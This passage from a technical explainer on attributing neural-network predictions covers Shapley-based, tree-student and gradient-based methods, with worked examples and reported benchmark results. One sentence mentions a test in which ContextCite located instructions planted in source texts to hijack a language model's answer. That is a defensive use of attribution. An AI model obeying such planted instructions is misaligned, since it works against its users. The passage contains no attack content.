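With equal weights, the worked function's attributions are (3/2, 1/2), which are also its Shapley values. The two match for any function of two features, but not for every function of three. Suppose the output is 1 when three features are all present and 0 otherwise. Each feature's Shapley value is 1/3, but its LIME coefficient without the penalty is $p^2$, or 1/4 with equal weights. Setting $p \approx 0.58$ would give 1/3 but divide two-feature interactions incorrectly, so no single width gives Shapley values for every function.

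Averaging the coefficients over all values of $p$ from 0 to 1 does give them. The averages of $1 + p$ and $p$ are 3/2 and 1/2, and the average of $p^2$ is 1/3. Lundberg and Lee showed in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) that a single linear fit is enough if it has no penalty and uses the weights

$$\pi(S) = \frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{s}\, s\, (d - s)},$$

where $s$ is the number of features present. This method is KernelSHAP. The weight is infinite for the empty and full sets, so the student must match the network exactly on both, which guarantees completeness. In the worked function this forces $b = 0$ and $w_1 + w_2 = 2$. The other two masks have equal weight, so the fit minimises $(1 - w_1)^2 + (0 - w_2)^2$, and the solution is again (3/2, 1/2).

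The weights are largest for masks with very few or very many features present. For the 24 features of the FICO data, a mask with one feature present has a weight of 1/24, while each of the 2.7 million masks with 12 present has a weight of about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. LIME's kernel never gives a nearly empty mask more weight than a nearly full one. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016) found that the choice between the two kernels greatly affects which features get credit for non-linear effects.

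With many features, the software samples masks in proportion to these weights and solves the regression on the sample, so every run of the network helps determine every coefficient. The student doesn't have to fit well for its coefficients to be the exact Shapley values. In the worked function they are exact even though the student is off by 1/2 on both single-feature masks. But when the regression uses only a sample of masks, the fit affects the accuracy. If the masked outputs are linear, KernelSHAP is exact as soon as it has enough different masks to determine the coefficients. The further the outputs are from linear, the more the result depends on which masks were drawn.

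### Tree students

A student that can represent interactions should therefore need fewer masks, provided that its own Shapley values are easy to compute. Decision trees meet both conditions. For the worked function, a tree can split on whether $x_1$ is present and, if it is, split again on whether $x_2$ is present. The tree's three leaves output 0, 1 and 2, which matches the function on all four masks. By the leaf formula for trees, the leaf with output 1 contributes 1/2 to $x_1$ and −1/2 to $x_2$, and the leaf with output 2 contributes 1 to each. The totals are 3/2 for $x_1$ and 1/2 for $x_2$.

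*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, May 2025) fits gradient-boosted trees to a language model's outputs on masked text. Each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The method then rewrites the trees as a Fourier expansion, a sum with one term for each set of features, and keeps the largest terms. About 200 terms were enough to preserve the fit in two of the paper's tasks. Formulas convert these terms into Shapley values or interaction values.

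Trees suit this purpose because they grow greedily, choosing one feature at a time, and so find a joint effect most easily when one of its features also matters alone. Butler and colleagues tested whether joint effects in language models follow this pattern. They dropped one feature from the largest terms for 20 inputs from two tasks, and more than 80% of the resulting smaller sets were also among the largest terms. A tree could easily miss an exclusive-or, where neither feature has any average effect alone.

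ProxySPEX returns the student's attributions, so any systematic error in the student remains even if they are computed exactly. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, add a correction. Shapley values are linear, so the network's Shapley values equal those of the student $g$ plus those of the residual $v - g$. The method computes the student's values exactly from its trees and estimates the residual's values by sampling.

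To estimate it, rearrange the Shapley formula so that each set's output appears once, with a weight $c_i(S)$ for feature $i$. The weight is $(s-1)!\,(d-s)!/d!$ if $S$ contains $i$ and $-s!\,(d-s-1)!/d!$ if it doesn't. If $S_1, \dots, S_m$ are random sets drawn with probabilities $q(S)$, the estimate is

$$\hat\phi_i = \phi_i(g) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{c_i(S_j)}{q(S_j)}\,\big[v(S_j) - g(S_j)\big].$$

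This method is called RegressionMSR. MSR stands for maximum sample reuse, because every sampled output contributes to every feature's estimate. Applying MSR directly to $v$ would also be correct on average but much noisier, because the noise would grow with the size of the outputs rather than only with the size of the student's errors.

If the tree for the worked function had stopped after its first split, it would predict 0 without $x_1$ and 3/2 with it, and its Shapley values would be (3/2, 0). The residuals on the four masks would be 0, −1/2, 0 and 1/2, with Shapley values (0, 1/2), so the two sets of Shapley values would again add up to (3/2, 1/2). If all four masks are equally likely to be drawn, an estimate of the share of $x_2$ that uses the tree and the residual from one draw has a standard deviation of 0.5. Without the tree, the standard deviation would be 2.2, and the same accuracy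 would take 19 times as many draws.

The correction removes the student's bias only if the student didn't train on the sets used to correct it. Trees fit the sets they were trained on more closely than others, so residuals on those sets are too small and the estimate stays too close to the student's own values. Witter and colleagues avoid this by splitting the sampled sets into ten parts, training ten students on a different nine parts each, and correcting each student with the remaining part. Without the split, the method still converges to the right answer as the sample grows to include every set, but its errors with trees were typically 1.8 times as large. Skipping the split also made the method 2.6 to 9.9 times faster.

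The table gives the average error on eight datasets with 40 network runs per feature. The error is the squared distance from the true Shapley values, relative to their size. Leverage SHAP is a version of KernelSHAP that chooses its masks more efficiently.

| Method | Relative squared error |
|---|---|
| RegressionMSR with trees | 0.00014 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.00046 |
| RegressionMSR with a linear student | 0.00054 |
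| KernelSHAP | 0.00088 |
| Sampling orders | 0.00148 |

The advantage of trees varied a lot. Their error was 31 times smaller than Leverage SHAP's on census data but slightly larger on house-price data, where both errors were negligible. With few runs, trees did worse than KernelSHAP because they had too little training data. The explained model was a neural network for datasets with fewer than 30 features and a random forest for the rest, where checking every mask was impossible. Using a random forest probably favoured a tree student.

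### When the correction does harm

Thies and colleagues extended this approach to interactions in May 2026 with ProxySHAP. Its exact formula for trees avoids the Fourier expansion, for which the computation required can grow exponentially with tree depth. Like the faster version of RegressionMSR, ProxySHAP uses the same masks to train and correct the student.

The correction can make estimates of interactions worse because it replaces a small systematic error with a large random one. With 100 features and all set sizes equally likely, the set containing only a given pair is drawn about once in 500,000 times, but its residual then gets a weight of about 5,000. Thies and colleagues prove that the variance for a single feature has an upper bound that grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, $n$. For interactions among $k$ features, the bound grows as $n^{k-1}$. Both bounds are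 inversely proportional to the number of masks.

Their rule of thumb is to correct interaction estimates when there are fewer than 30 features, or when the number of masks is much larger than $n^{k-1}$. In their experiments with medium-sized problems, the second condition held only above 10,000 masks. The correction reliably improves ordinary Shapley values, so the rule isn't needed for them.

Thies and colleagues tested ProxySHAP on 54 datasets of tables, images, text, graphs and image–text pairs, usually explaining 30 inputs from each dataset. With both few and many masks, it had lower errors than ProxySPEX and an extension of KernelSHAP to interactions, often by orders of magnitude. Many of the models for tables were themselves boosted trees, but the advantage also held for transformers and graph networks. A linear student with pairwise terms sometimes beat the trees, though it became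 impractical with many features. For CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, the correction made the calculation about ten times slower without improving the explanations.

### One student for many inputs

All these students are discarded after a single explanation. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *FastSHAP*, instead train one neural network that takes an input and returns all its Shapley values at once. They don't need to know any true Shapley values to train it. They draw an input $x$ from the data and a mask $S$ with KernelSHAP's probabilities, and minimise the average of

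$$\Big(v_x(S) - v_x(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i(x)\Big)^2.$$

This is KernelSHAP's regression with the coefficients replaced by a network's outputs. To enforce completeness, one can subtract the sum of the outputs from the required total and add an equal share of the difference to each feature. A flexible enough network with enough data would learn the exact Shapley values. For the worked function with baseline (0, 0), these are $x_1 + x_1x_2^2/2$ for $x_1$ and $x_1x_2^2/2$ for $x_2$.

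On three tabular datasets with 12 to 96 features, KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000 runs of the explained model per input to match FastSHAP's accuracy, and the best sampling method needed 200 to 500. FastSHAP's estimates are therefore good but not exact, and an analyst who wants a more accurate answer for one input has to use sampling.

For images, the comparison of times is more informative. The table gives minutes of computation for 1,000 images, each divided into 196 regions.

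| Dataset | Training FastSHAP | Explaining with FastSHAP | Explaining with KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 694 | 0.04 | 454 |
| Imagenette | 146 | 0.04 | 1,090 |

The time saved exceeds the training time after about 1,500 images in the first case and 130 in the second. Computing true Shapley values for images was infeasible, so these times don't compare methods of equal accuracy. FastSHAP's default masking uses a second network trained to predict from partly masked inputs, so it estimates conditional rather than marginal values.

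*INSTASHAP* (Enouen and Liu, 2025) replaces FastSHAP's unrestricted network with an additive model. Each term depends on one feature or a small group of features, and is dropped during training whenever any of those features is masked. Dividing each term equally among its features then directly gives the Shapley values. In experiments with synthetic functions of ten features, this model learned Shapley values more accurately than FastSHAP.

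Training under masking can also determine how the student divides an effect between features. In Janzing's example, the model returns $x_1$ and the two features are always equal, so an ordinary additive student can divide the effect between them in any way. InstaSHAP must also match the conditional outputs when only one feature is present. At (1, 1), knowing either feature or both raises the expected output by 1/2. The single-feature terms must therefore both be 1/2, and the pairwise term must be −1/2 because the second feature adds no information to the first. This gives Shapley values of 1/4 each.

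The pairwise terms are essential. With single-feature terms only, InstaSHAP's answer for the worked function with marginal masking at (1, 1) is (4/3, 0), the same as the ordinary additive student's. With a pairwise term it is (5/3, 1/3), the correct Shapley values. Enouen and Liu report how well additive models of both kinds predict on real data:

| Task | Neural network | Single-feature terms | Larger terms added |
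|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals (normalised squared error) | 6.6% | 17.4% | 6.2% |
| Type of forest (accuracy) | 80.4% | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Bird species in photographs (accuracy) | 65.0% | 33.2% | 46.8% |

For the photographs, even the larger terms, which covered patches of up to three by three regions, left a wide gap. Enouen and Liu suggest using such comparisons as a test, trusting Shapley values only where a model with single-feature terms does about as well as the network. A large gap is a useful warning, although it may also mean the additive model was badly trained. Individual predictions can still be far off when the gap is small. The additive student of the worked function, for example, had an $R^2$ of 95% but missed a third of the prediction at (1, 1).

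### Attribution to parts of a prompt

For a language model, the features can be the words, sentences or documents in a prompt, and masking can mean deleting them. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses this to find which sentences of a source text led a model to make a particular statement. It deletes a random subset of the sentences, half of them on average, and computes the logit of the probability that the model still produces the statement. It repeats this with different deletions, then fits a linear student to the logits with LASSO, whose penalty sets most of the coefficients to exactly zero.

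The penalty reduces the number of times the model must be run. In one example, 32 runs were enough to fit the student for a text of 98 sentences. Ordinary regression can't determine 98 coefficients from 32 outputs, but LASSO can find the important ones if there are few of them. Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked whether there are few by counting the sentences whose removal changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. There were usually a handful, even in long texts.

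The ContextCite paper tested its method with two fairly small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, on up to 1,000 examples from each of three summarisation and question-answering datasets. It measured how far the statement's probability fell after deleting the highest-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted the ranking of probabilities after random deletions. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention weights, gradients, similarity of meaning and removing one sentence at a time. The second measure favours it somewhat, because the student trains on random deletions of the same kind. In a more practical test, on texts with hidden instructions that hijacked the model's answer, ContextCite ranked the planted instruction first more than 95% of the time.

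*AttriBoT* (2024) describes ContextCite as an approximation to removing one sentence at a time, which is accurate only if the sentences' effects are additive. Suppose two sentences contain the same fact and either is enough to raise the logit by 1. Removing one sentence changes nothing while the other remains, so removing one at a time gives both a score of zero. ContextCite deletes sentences at random, so each sentence makes a difference in the half of cases where the other is deleted, and both get 1/2. These scores are more useful for tracing a statement to its sources.

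These scores measure what caused the model to make a statement, not whether the source supports it. If the model made the statement because it misread a sentence, that sentence should still get a high score. When ContextCite explains one statement, it holds the earlier part of the answer fixed, so a statement that repeats something from earlier might get low scores for every sentence in the source, even though the fact originally came from there.

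Linear students stop improving once the remaining error comes from interactions between features. Butler and colleagues compared ProxySPEX, which fits trees, with LASSO, which is linear, on film reviews of 256 to 512 words, questions about texts of 64 to 128 sentences or 256 to 512 words, and images with captions. They used between two and eight times $n\log_2 n$ masks for $n$ features, which is 768 to 3,072 runs for 64 sentences and 9,216 to 36,864 for 512 words. ProxySPEX's $R^2$ on new masks was about 15% to 25% higher on average, and the gap grew with the number of masks. Removing the features that ProxySPEX selected also changed the outputs over 20% more than removing those LASSO selected. An earlier interaction method, SPEX, needed about ten times as many runs as ProxySPEX for the same fidelity. For most questions about a long prompt, it seems sensible to start with a few dozen runs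 and a linear student, and to use more runs and fit trees only if the linear student predicts poorly on new masks.

Another kind of student multiplies effects instead of adding them. The masked outputs of the worked function are exactly the product $z_1(1 + z_2)$. In *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026) fit compact models built from such products and can also compute Shapley values from them. Their features are mostly groups of training examples, and each output requires training a model on the chosen groups. On an artificial task that required combining facts from several of 24 groups, a product-based student fitted to 1,024 of the 16.8 million possible subsets had 89% less error than a linear student. On a less artificial task of learning facts, the $R^2$ rose only from 0.58 to 0.67. Products could also suit prompts in which an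 answer needs several sentences at once, because one product can represent an interaction of any size, while a linear student with interaction terms would need a separate term for it.

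## Computing gradient-based attributions

Masking methods get one number from each run of the network. A *backward pass*, the calculation that training uses to find gradients, gives the slope of the output for every feature at once. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, compare the computation needed for a 100-by-100-pixel image. Sampling one order of the pixels for Shapley values takes 10,000 runs of the network, while their method, integrated gradients, takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

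The methods below differ in how they convert a gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to a feature, into that feature's contribution. In the table, $\sigma$ is the amount of noise that SmoothGrad adds to the input.

| Method | Baseline | Backward passes | Complete? | Attributions at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | None | 1 | No | 2, 2 |
| Gradient × input | Zero | 1 | Only for some functions | 2, 2 |
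| SmoothGrad | None | About 50 | No | $2 + \sigma^2$, 2 |
| Integrated gradients | One chosen input, here (0, 0) | 20 to 300 | Yes, with enough steps | 4/3, 2/3 |
| Expected gradients | The data | 1 per random draw | Yes, on average | 13/9, 5/9 |

### Slopes at the input

The gradient of the worked function is $(1 + x_2^2,\; 2x_1x_2)$, which is (2, 2) at (1, 1). Raising either feature by 0.01 therefore raises the output by about 0.02. The gradient measures the effect of a small change, but not how much a feature has contributed. At (1, 0), for example, the slope for $x_2$ is zero, although moving $x_2$ to 1 would double the output.

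Gradient × input multiplies each slope by the feature's value:

$$\phi_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

In a linear model, gradient × input is the coefficient times the value, which is exactly what the feature adds to the output. For other models, *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a first-order approximation to the effect of setting the input to zero. The approximation can be poor. At (1, 1) both features have the value 1, so the attributions are again (2, 2). They sum to 4, but setting both features to zero changes the output by only 2, from 2 to 0.

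The 4 is the slope at $\alpha = 1$ of $\alpha + \alpha^3$, which is the output when both features equal $\alpha$. Gradient × input is complete when the output grows in proportion to $\alpha$. This holds for linear functions without a constant and for networks of *ReLUs* (rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) without bias terms, the constants usually added to each unit's input.

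Both methods fail when the output has flattened out, a problem known as *saturation*. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-feature network, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$. Its output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays there. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so both methods give the feature an attribution of zero even though it fully determines the output.

Explaining a probability rather than its logit makes saturation worse. The slope of a probability $p$ with respect to its logit is $p(1 - p)$, so when a binary classifier outputs $p = 0.9999$, the gradient of the probability is about 10,000 times smaller than the gradient of the logit. Explaining the logit removes this factor, but units inside the network can still saturate.

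### Noisy gradients

Gradients can also change abruptly between inputs that look the same. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, changed a photograph so slightly that people could not see the difference, and the slopes for a single pixel's red, green and blue values fluctuated sharply along the way. Their remedy is to average the gradient over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x + \varepsilon_j), \qquad \varepsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

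Suppose the network has learned the function from the worked example plus the earlier ripple, $0.01\sin(100x_1)$, which hardly affects the output but changes the slope by up to 1. With $\sigma = 0.2$, averaging the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the input reduces the ripple's effect on the slope to about 0.1, and more copies reduce it further. The rest of the function is smooth, so SmoothGrad barely changes its gradient, from (2, 2) to (2.04, 2).

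Judging by eye, Smilkov and colleagues found that noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values usually worked well and that the maps hardly changed beyond 50 noisy copies. In a random sample of 200 images, SmoothGrad's maps picked out the object more coherently than plain or integrated gradients did. But a cleaner map isn't necessarily more accurate, and they acknowledge that scattered pixels may matter to a network. Sarpong and Commey point out that SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of a blurred network, whose output is the original network's average output over noisy copies of the input. How well the map explains the original network depends on how similar the two networks are.

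Another version of the formula averages the absolute values of the gradients. At (1, 0), the signed average for $x_2$ is zero because positive and negative slopes cancel, while the average absolute value is 0.32 with $\sigma = 0.2$ and roughly doubles if $\sigma$ doubles. Anyone publishing a map should therefore report which version they used and the noise level.

When gradients are displayed as a map, a few extreme pixels can stretch the colour scale until the rest looks black, so Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile. They also warn that multiplying the gradient by the input hides black pixels if black has the value zero, the same problem as with an all-black baseline.

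### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients avoids saturation by collecting slopes all the way from a baseline $x'$ to the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

The integral is the average slope along the straight line between the two points. In the saturated network, as the feature goes from 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average slope is 1/2 and the feature changes by 2, so its attribution is 1, which is correct.

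For the worked function with baseline (0, 0), both features equal $\alpha$ along the line, so

$$\phi_1 = \int_0^1 (1 + \alpha^2)\,d\alpha = \tfrac{4}{3}, \qquad \phi_2 = \int_0^1 2\alpha^2\,d\alpha = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

The attributions sum to 2. Completeness holds in general because each feature's slope times its speed along the line is its share of the output's rate of change. Adding up these shares over all features and along the whole line gives the total change in the output.

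*A Unified Taylor Framework for Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2020) gives a quick way to check such results. When the function is a sum of products of powers and the baseline is zero, each feature's share of a product is its exponent divided by the sum of the exponents in that product. For example, $x_1$ gets 1/3 of $x_1x_2^2$ and $x_2$ gets 2/3.

Software approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at $m$ points. Sundararajan and colleagues use the points $1/m, 2/m, \dots, 1$. With one step and a zero baseline, this is gradient × input, and the attributions for the worked function sum to 4. With 20 steps they are 1.36 and 0.72, and their sum is still 4% too high. Taking the gradient at the middle of each step instead gives a sum of 1.99 with five steps, while the original formula needs about 150 to get as close.

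A large *completeness gap*, the difference between the sum of the attributions and the actual change in output, indicates too few steps. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking it every time. They found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to approximate the integral within 5%, but used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was highly nonlinear. A small gap doesn't guarantee accurate attributions, because errors can cancel. For $x_1^2 - x_2^2$ at (1, 1), the correct attributions with a baseline of zero are 1 and −1. A single step gives 2 and −2, but the gap is still zero.

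Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline input that contains no signal and produces an output near zero, such as a black image. For text, they replace each word's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents it, with zeros. The zero embedding doesn't correspond to a real word, but training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings, so it can represent an unimportant word.

Even with a fixed baseline, the attributions depend on the path. For example, integrating along the curved path $(\alpha, \alpha^2)$, which also runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), gives attributions of 6/5 and 4/5. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal shares to interchangeable features with equal values. This is a good reason to use it, but the line can pass through inputs unlike any in the training data, where the network's slopes may be meaningless.

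Sundararajan and colleagues found a design fault when they applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a target such as a protein. Several atoms in the same molecule received identical attributions despite having different neighbours. This happened because the network did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so it could not tell these atoms apart.

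### Expected gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, replace the single baseline with the whole dataset:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\right].$$

Here $x'$ is a random example from the data and $\alpha$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The formula averages integrated gradients over all the baselines, so the attributions sum to the output minus the average output.

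For the worked function, write the baseline as $(a, b)$, with both coordinates uniform on $[-1, 1]$. Since $1 - a$ averages 1 and is independent of $b$,

$$\phi_1 = 1 + \mathbb{E}_b\int_0^1 \big(b + \alpha(1-b)\big)^2 d\alpha = 1 + \mathbb{E}_b\left[\frac{1 + b + b^2}{3}\right] = \tfrac{13}{9}.$$

For $x_2$, averaging over $a$ leaves $\alpha$ in place of $x_1$, and averaging over $b$ then gives

$$\phi_2 = \int_0^1 2\alpha\left(\tfrac{4}{3}\alpha - \tfrac{1}{3}\right)d\alpha = \tfrac{8}{9} - \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{5}{9}.$$

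Averaging the expression in brackets over many draws of a baseline and an $\alpha$ gives an estimate of these values. With 100 draws, the standard errors here are about 0.09 for $x_1$ and 0.08 for $x_2$. Unlike a sampled order of features, a finite set of draws doesn't automatically satisfy completeness, so the completeness gap is informative for this method too.

Erion and colleagues needed a method that took little compute because they wanted to penalise undesirable attributions while training a network. One draw per example at each step was enough, since the errors averaged out over training. In earlier work, penalising integrated gradients had made training up to 30 times slower.

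Software often calls the method GradientSHAP, and Sarpong and Commey describe it as an estimator of the expected Shapley value. That description is misleading when features interact. The marginal Shapley values of the worked function are 5/3 and 1/3, but the method converges to 13/9 and 5/9 as the number of draws increases.

### Changed backward rules

Two other methods change the rules of the backward pass. DeepLIFT runs the network on both the input and a baseline, and replaces each unit's slope with its change in output divided by its change in input. In the saturated network, moving $x$ from 0 to 2 lowers the ReLU's input by 2 and its output by 1, so the ratio is 1/2 and the feature's attribution is again 1. DeepLIFT achieves completeness with a single backward pass. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) adds a rule that treats positive and negative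 contributions separately, to find dependencies that other methods miss.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output and divides it among the units of the layer below, in proportion to what each adds to the sum entering the unit above, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the features. The shares become huge if positive and negative terms nearly cancel, so most versions add a small constant to the sum before dividing by it. Shrikumar and colleagues prove that the basic rule reduces to gradient × input when the calculation includes the bias terms and all activations are piecewise linear, as ReLUs are.

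The drawback of changed rules is that the attributions can depend on how a network computes its output. Sundararajan and colleagues give two ReLU networks that return the same output for every input:

$$\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big).$$

At (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), DeepLIFT's ratio rule gives (3/2, −1/2) for the first and (2, −1) for the second, while integrated gradients gives (3/2, −1/2) for both. The ratio rule therefore depends on the implementation, although Sarpong and Commey list it as independent. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) accepts this criticism of both DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation.

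### Filtering the gradient

A more recent method, AGOP-IxG, uses gradients from the training data to filter the gradient at one input. Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, designed it for tabular classifiers. AGOP stands for *average gradient outer product*, the matrix

$$M = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} g_j g_j^\top,$$

where $g_j$ is the gradient of the predicted class's score at training example $j$. The method keeps only the matrix's main directions, those whose eigenvalues exceed 1% of the largest, and calls the result $M_K$. For a new input $x$ with gradient $g$, it computes

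$$e_i = (x_i - \bar{x}_i)\,(M_K\,g)_i,$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average training input. It then takes absolute values and scales them to sum to 1. After the initial pass over the training data, each explanation takes one backward pass.

For the worked function, $M$ has 28/15 and 4/9 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and both directions pass the threshold. The shares at (1, 1) are 81% for $x_1$ and 19% for $x_2$. These shares have no signs and don't measure parts of the output. They also depend on the features' units, because $M$ contains squared slopes. Recording $x_1$ in units half the size would change the shares to 51% and 49%. Katakam avoids this in the synthetic tests by standardising the features. The method did well in those tests but had no advantage on real data.

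The filter favours directions in which the network's output varies consistently across the training data. This suppresses noise, but it could also hide a feature that the network uses only for a few unusual inputs, and those may be the inputs someone wants to explain.

### Gradients and masks as local students

Gradient and masking methods look very different, but Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight of them fit a linear student to the network around one input. Each chooses the student $g$ that minimises

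$$\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[\ell(f, g, x, \xi)\big],$$

where $\xi$ is a random change to the input $x$ and $\ell$ is the loss. The methods differ in the neighbourhood, which is the set of changed inputs, and in what the student has to match. Removed features are set to zero.

| Method | Neighbourhood | What the student matches |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise added to the features | Gradients |
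| Plain gradient | The same, as the noise shrinks to zero | Gradients |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise added to the features | Outputs |
| Integrated gradients | The input scaled by a factor from 0 to 1 | Gradients |
| Gradient × input | The input scaled by a factor approaching 1 | Gradients |
| LIME | Masks, weighted towards the full input | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Masks with Shapley weights | Outputs |
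| Occlusion | One feature removed at a time | Changes in output |

The gradient rows follow because the average of a set of slopes is the single value that best matches them in squared error. This gives SmoothGrad directly. For integrated gradients, the student's inputs are scaling factors, one per feature, and the slope with respect to each factor is the feature's value times its gradient. All the factors must take the same value, which keeps the scaled input on the straight line from zero. If they varied independently, the attributions for the worked function would be (4/3, 1/2), which don't satisfy completeness.

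A student that matches the network's gradients on average can still predict its outputs incorrectly. At the point $(\alpha, \alpha)$ on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the integrated-gradients student predicts $2\alpha$, while the network outputs $\alpha + \alpha^3$. They agree at both ends of the line, but at the midpoint the student predicts 1 and the network outputs 0.625.

C-LIME is a version of LIME that adds continuous noise instead of masking features. It never computes a gradient, yet with enough samples it gives the same answer as SmoothGrad. Minimising its squared error gives

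$$\sigma^2 w = \mathbb{E}\big[\xi\, f(x + \xi)\big] = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x + \xi)\big],$$

where $w$ holds the student's coefficients. The second step is Stein's lemma, a standard result about Gaussian noise. The coefficients are therefore the average gradient. Agarwal and colleagues had proved the same link in 2021 by another route. An analyst who can run a network but can't see inside it can thus approximate SmoothGrad by fitting a student.

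Han and colleagues require the average loss to be zero if and only if the student and the network agree throughout the neighbourhood. Squared error meets this condition. Matching gradients meets it up to a constant, because two functions with the same slopes can differ by a fixed amount. Matching the absolute values of the network's gradients does not meet it, because a student with a slope of 2 would appear to fit a network with a slope of −2. DeepLIFT falls outside the framework because its attributions can differ between networks with identical outputs.

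### No best neighbourhood

The framework leads to what Han and colleagues call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let $d(f, G)$ be the smallest worst-case loss that any student in the class $G$ can achieve over all possible inputs. However well a student in $G$ fits one neighbourhood, its worst loss in some other neighbourhood is at least $d(f, G)$. To prove this, they find the input where the student's loss is largest and use the line from $x$ to that input as the new neighbourhood.

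For the worked function on $[-1, 1]$, the best linear student in this sense is $1.5x_1$. Its error never exceeds 1/2 on the square, though it reaches 1/2 at (1, 1). The plain gradient at (1, 1) gives the student $2x_1 + 2x_2 - 2$, which is almost perfect close to (1, 1) but has an error of 4 at (1, −1), where it predicts −2 and the network outputs 2.

The theorem doesn't make all methods equally good, because the neighbourhood in which a student fails may not matter to anyone. The analyst therefore has to choose the neighbourhood and the test before asking which explanation is best. In experiments by Han and colleagues, plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best when the test added noise to features, and the other methods did best when the test set features to zero.

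To narrow the choice, Han and colleagues propose that a method should recover the network whenever the network belongs to the student's model class. For a linear network with continuous features, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME return the coefficients. The other five methods return each coefficient times the feature's value. Han and colleagues therefore recommend the first three, or versions of integrated gradients and gradient × input that omit the final multiplication by the input.

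That recommendation suits measuring how the output responds to small changes. It is less convincing for attribution, which divides an output among the features, because a feature's contribution to a linear model is exactly its coefficient times its value. Omitting the multiplication also generally loses completeness.

Their advice to avoid gradients for yes/no features is stronger. When both features are 0 or 1, $x_1 + x_1x_2$ and $x_1 + x_1x_2^2$ are the same function, and masking methods with a zero baseline give them the same attributions. Integrated gradients from (0, 0) to (1, 1) gives (3/2, 1/2) for the first and (4/3, 2/3) for the second, because its path passes through fractional values that no real input can have.

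## Why the methods divide an interaction differently, and how to find the cause

Six methods have now given six different answers for the same prediction of the worked function, $f(1, 1) = 2$.

| Method | Measured from | Attributions | Sum | Main effect of $x_1$ | Interaction credit to $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive student | Inputs on $[-1, 1]$ | 4/3, 0 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 0, 0 |
| Marginal Shapley values | Inputs on $[-1, 1]$ | 5/3, 1/3 | 2 | 4/3 | 1/3, 1/3 |
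| Expected gradients | Inputs on $[-1, 1]$ | 13/9, 5/9 | 2 | 4/3 | 1/9, 5/9 |
| Single-baseline Shapley values | (0, 0) | 3/2, 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Integrated gradients | (0, 0) | 4/3, 2/3 | 2 | 1 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| Gradient × input | (0, 0) | 2, 2 | 4 | 1 | 1, 2 |

The last two columns account for all the differences. The main effect of $x_1$ is 4/3 when measured from the average output and 1 when measured from (0, 0), which leaves an interaction of 2/3 or 1, respectively. Every method assigns $x_1$ its whole main effect, and $x_2$ has none. The additive student drops the interaction because no sum of single-feature curves can express it. Gradient × input assigns three times the interaction's actual value. The other four methods assign the correct total but split it between the features in different proportions.

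Two methods can give a feature the same attribution by coincidence. The additive student and integrated gradients both give 4/3 to $x_1$, but the student's 4/3 is a main effect, while the integrated gradients value is a smaller main effect plus a third of the interaction.

### Equal shares and shares by exponent

*Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) describes attribution methods by how they divide *synergies*, its term for interactions measured from a single baseline. A synergy depends only on its own features and is zero whenever any of them is at its baseline value. If single-feature terms and the constant also count as synergies, every function can be written as a sum of synergies in exactly one way. With baseline (0, 0), the synergies in the worked function are $x_1$ and $x_1x_2^2$.

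Shapley values are the only linear attribution method that splits every synergy equally among its features. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero instead divides a product of powers in proportion to the exponents:

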